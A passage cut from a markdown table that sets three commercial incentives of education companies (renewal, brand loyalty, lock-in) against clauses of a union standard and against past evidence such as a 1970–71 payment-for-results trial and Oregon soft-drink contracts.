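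| Renewal: raising the figures that officials check | None in the union Standard; outcome-based payment could help | In the 1970–71 trial, paying companies for test gains produced no better results than ordinary classes |
| Future customers: winning students' and teachers' loyalty | Principles 1 and 3 stop a company from exploiting students' data, but no clause limits loyalty to a brand | None |
| Lock-in: making it costly for a school to leave | Principle 9, on free export and barriers to switching | None yet. Refunds owed under Oregon's soft-drink contracts show the kind of barrier it might remove |
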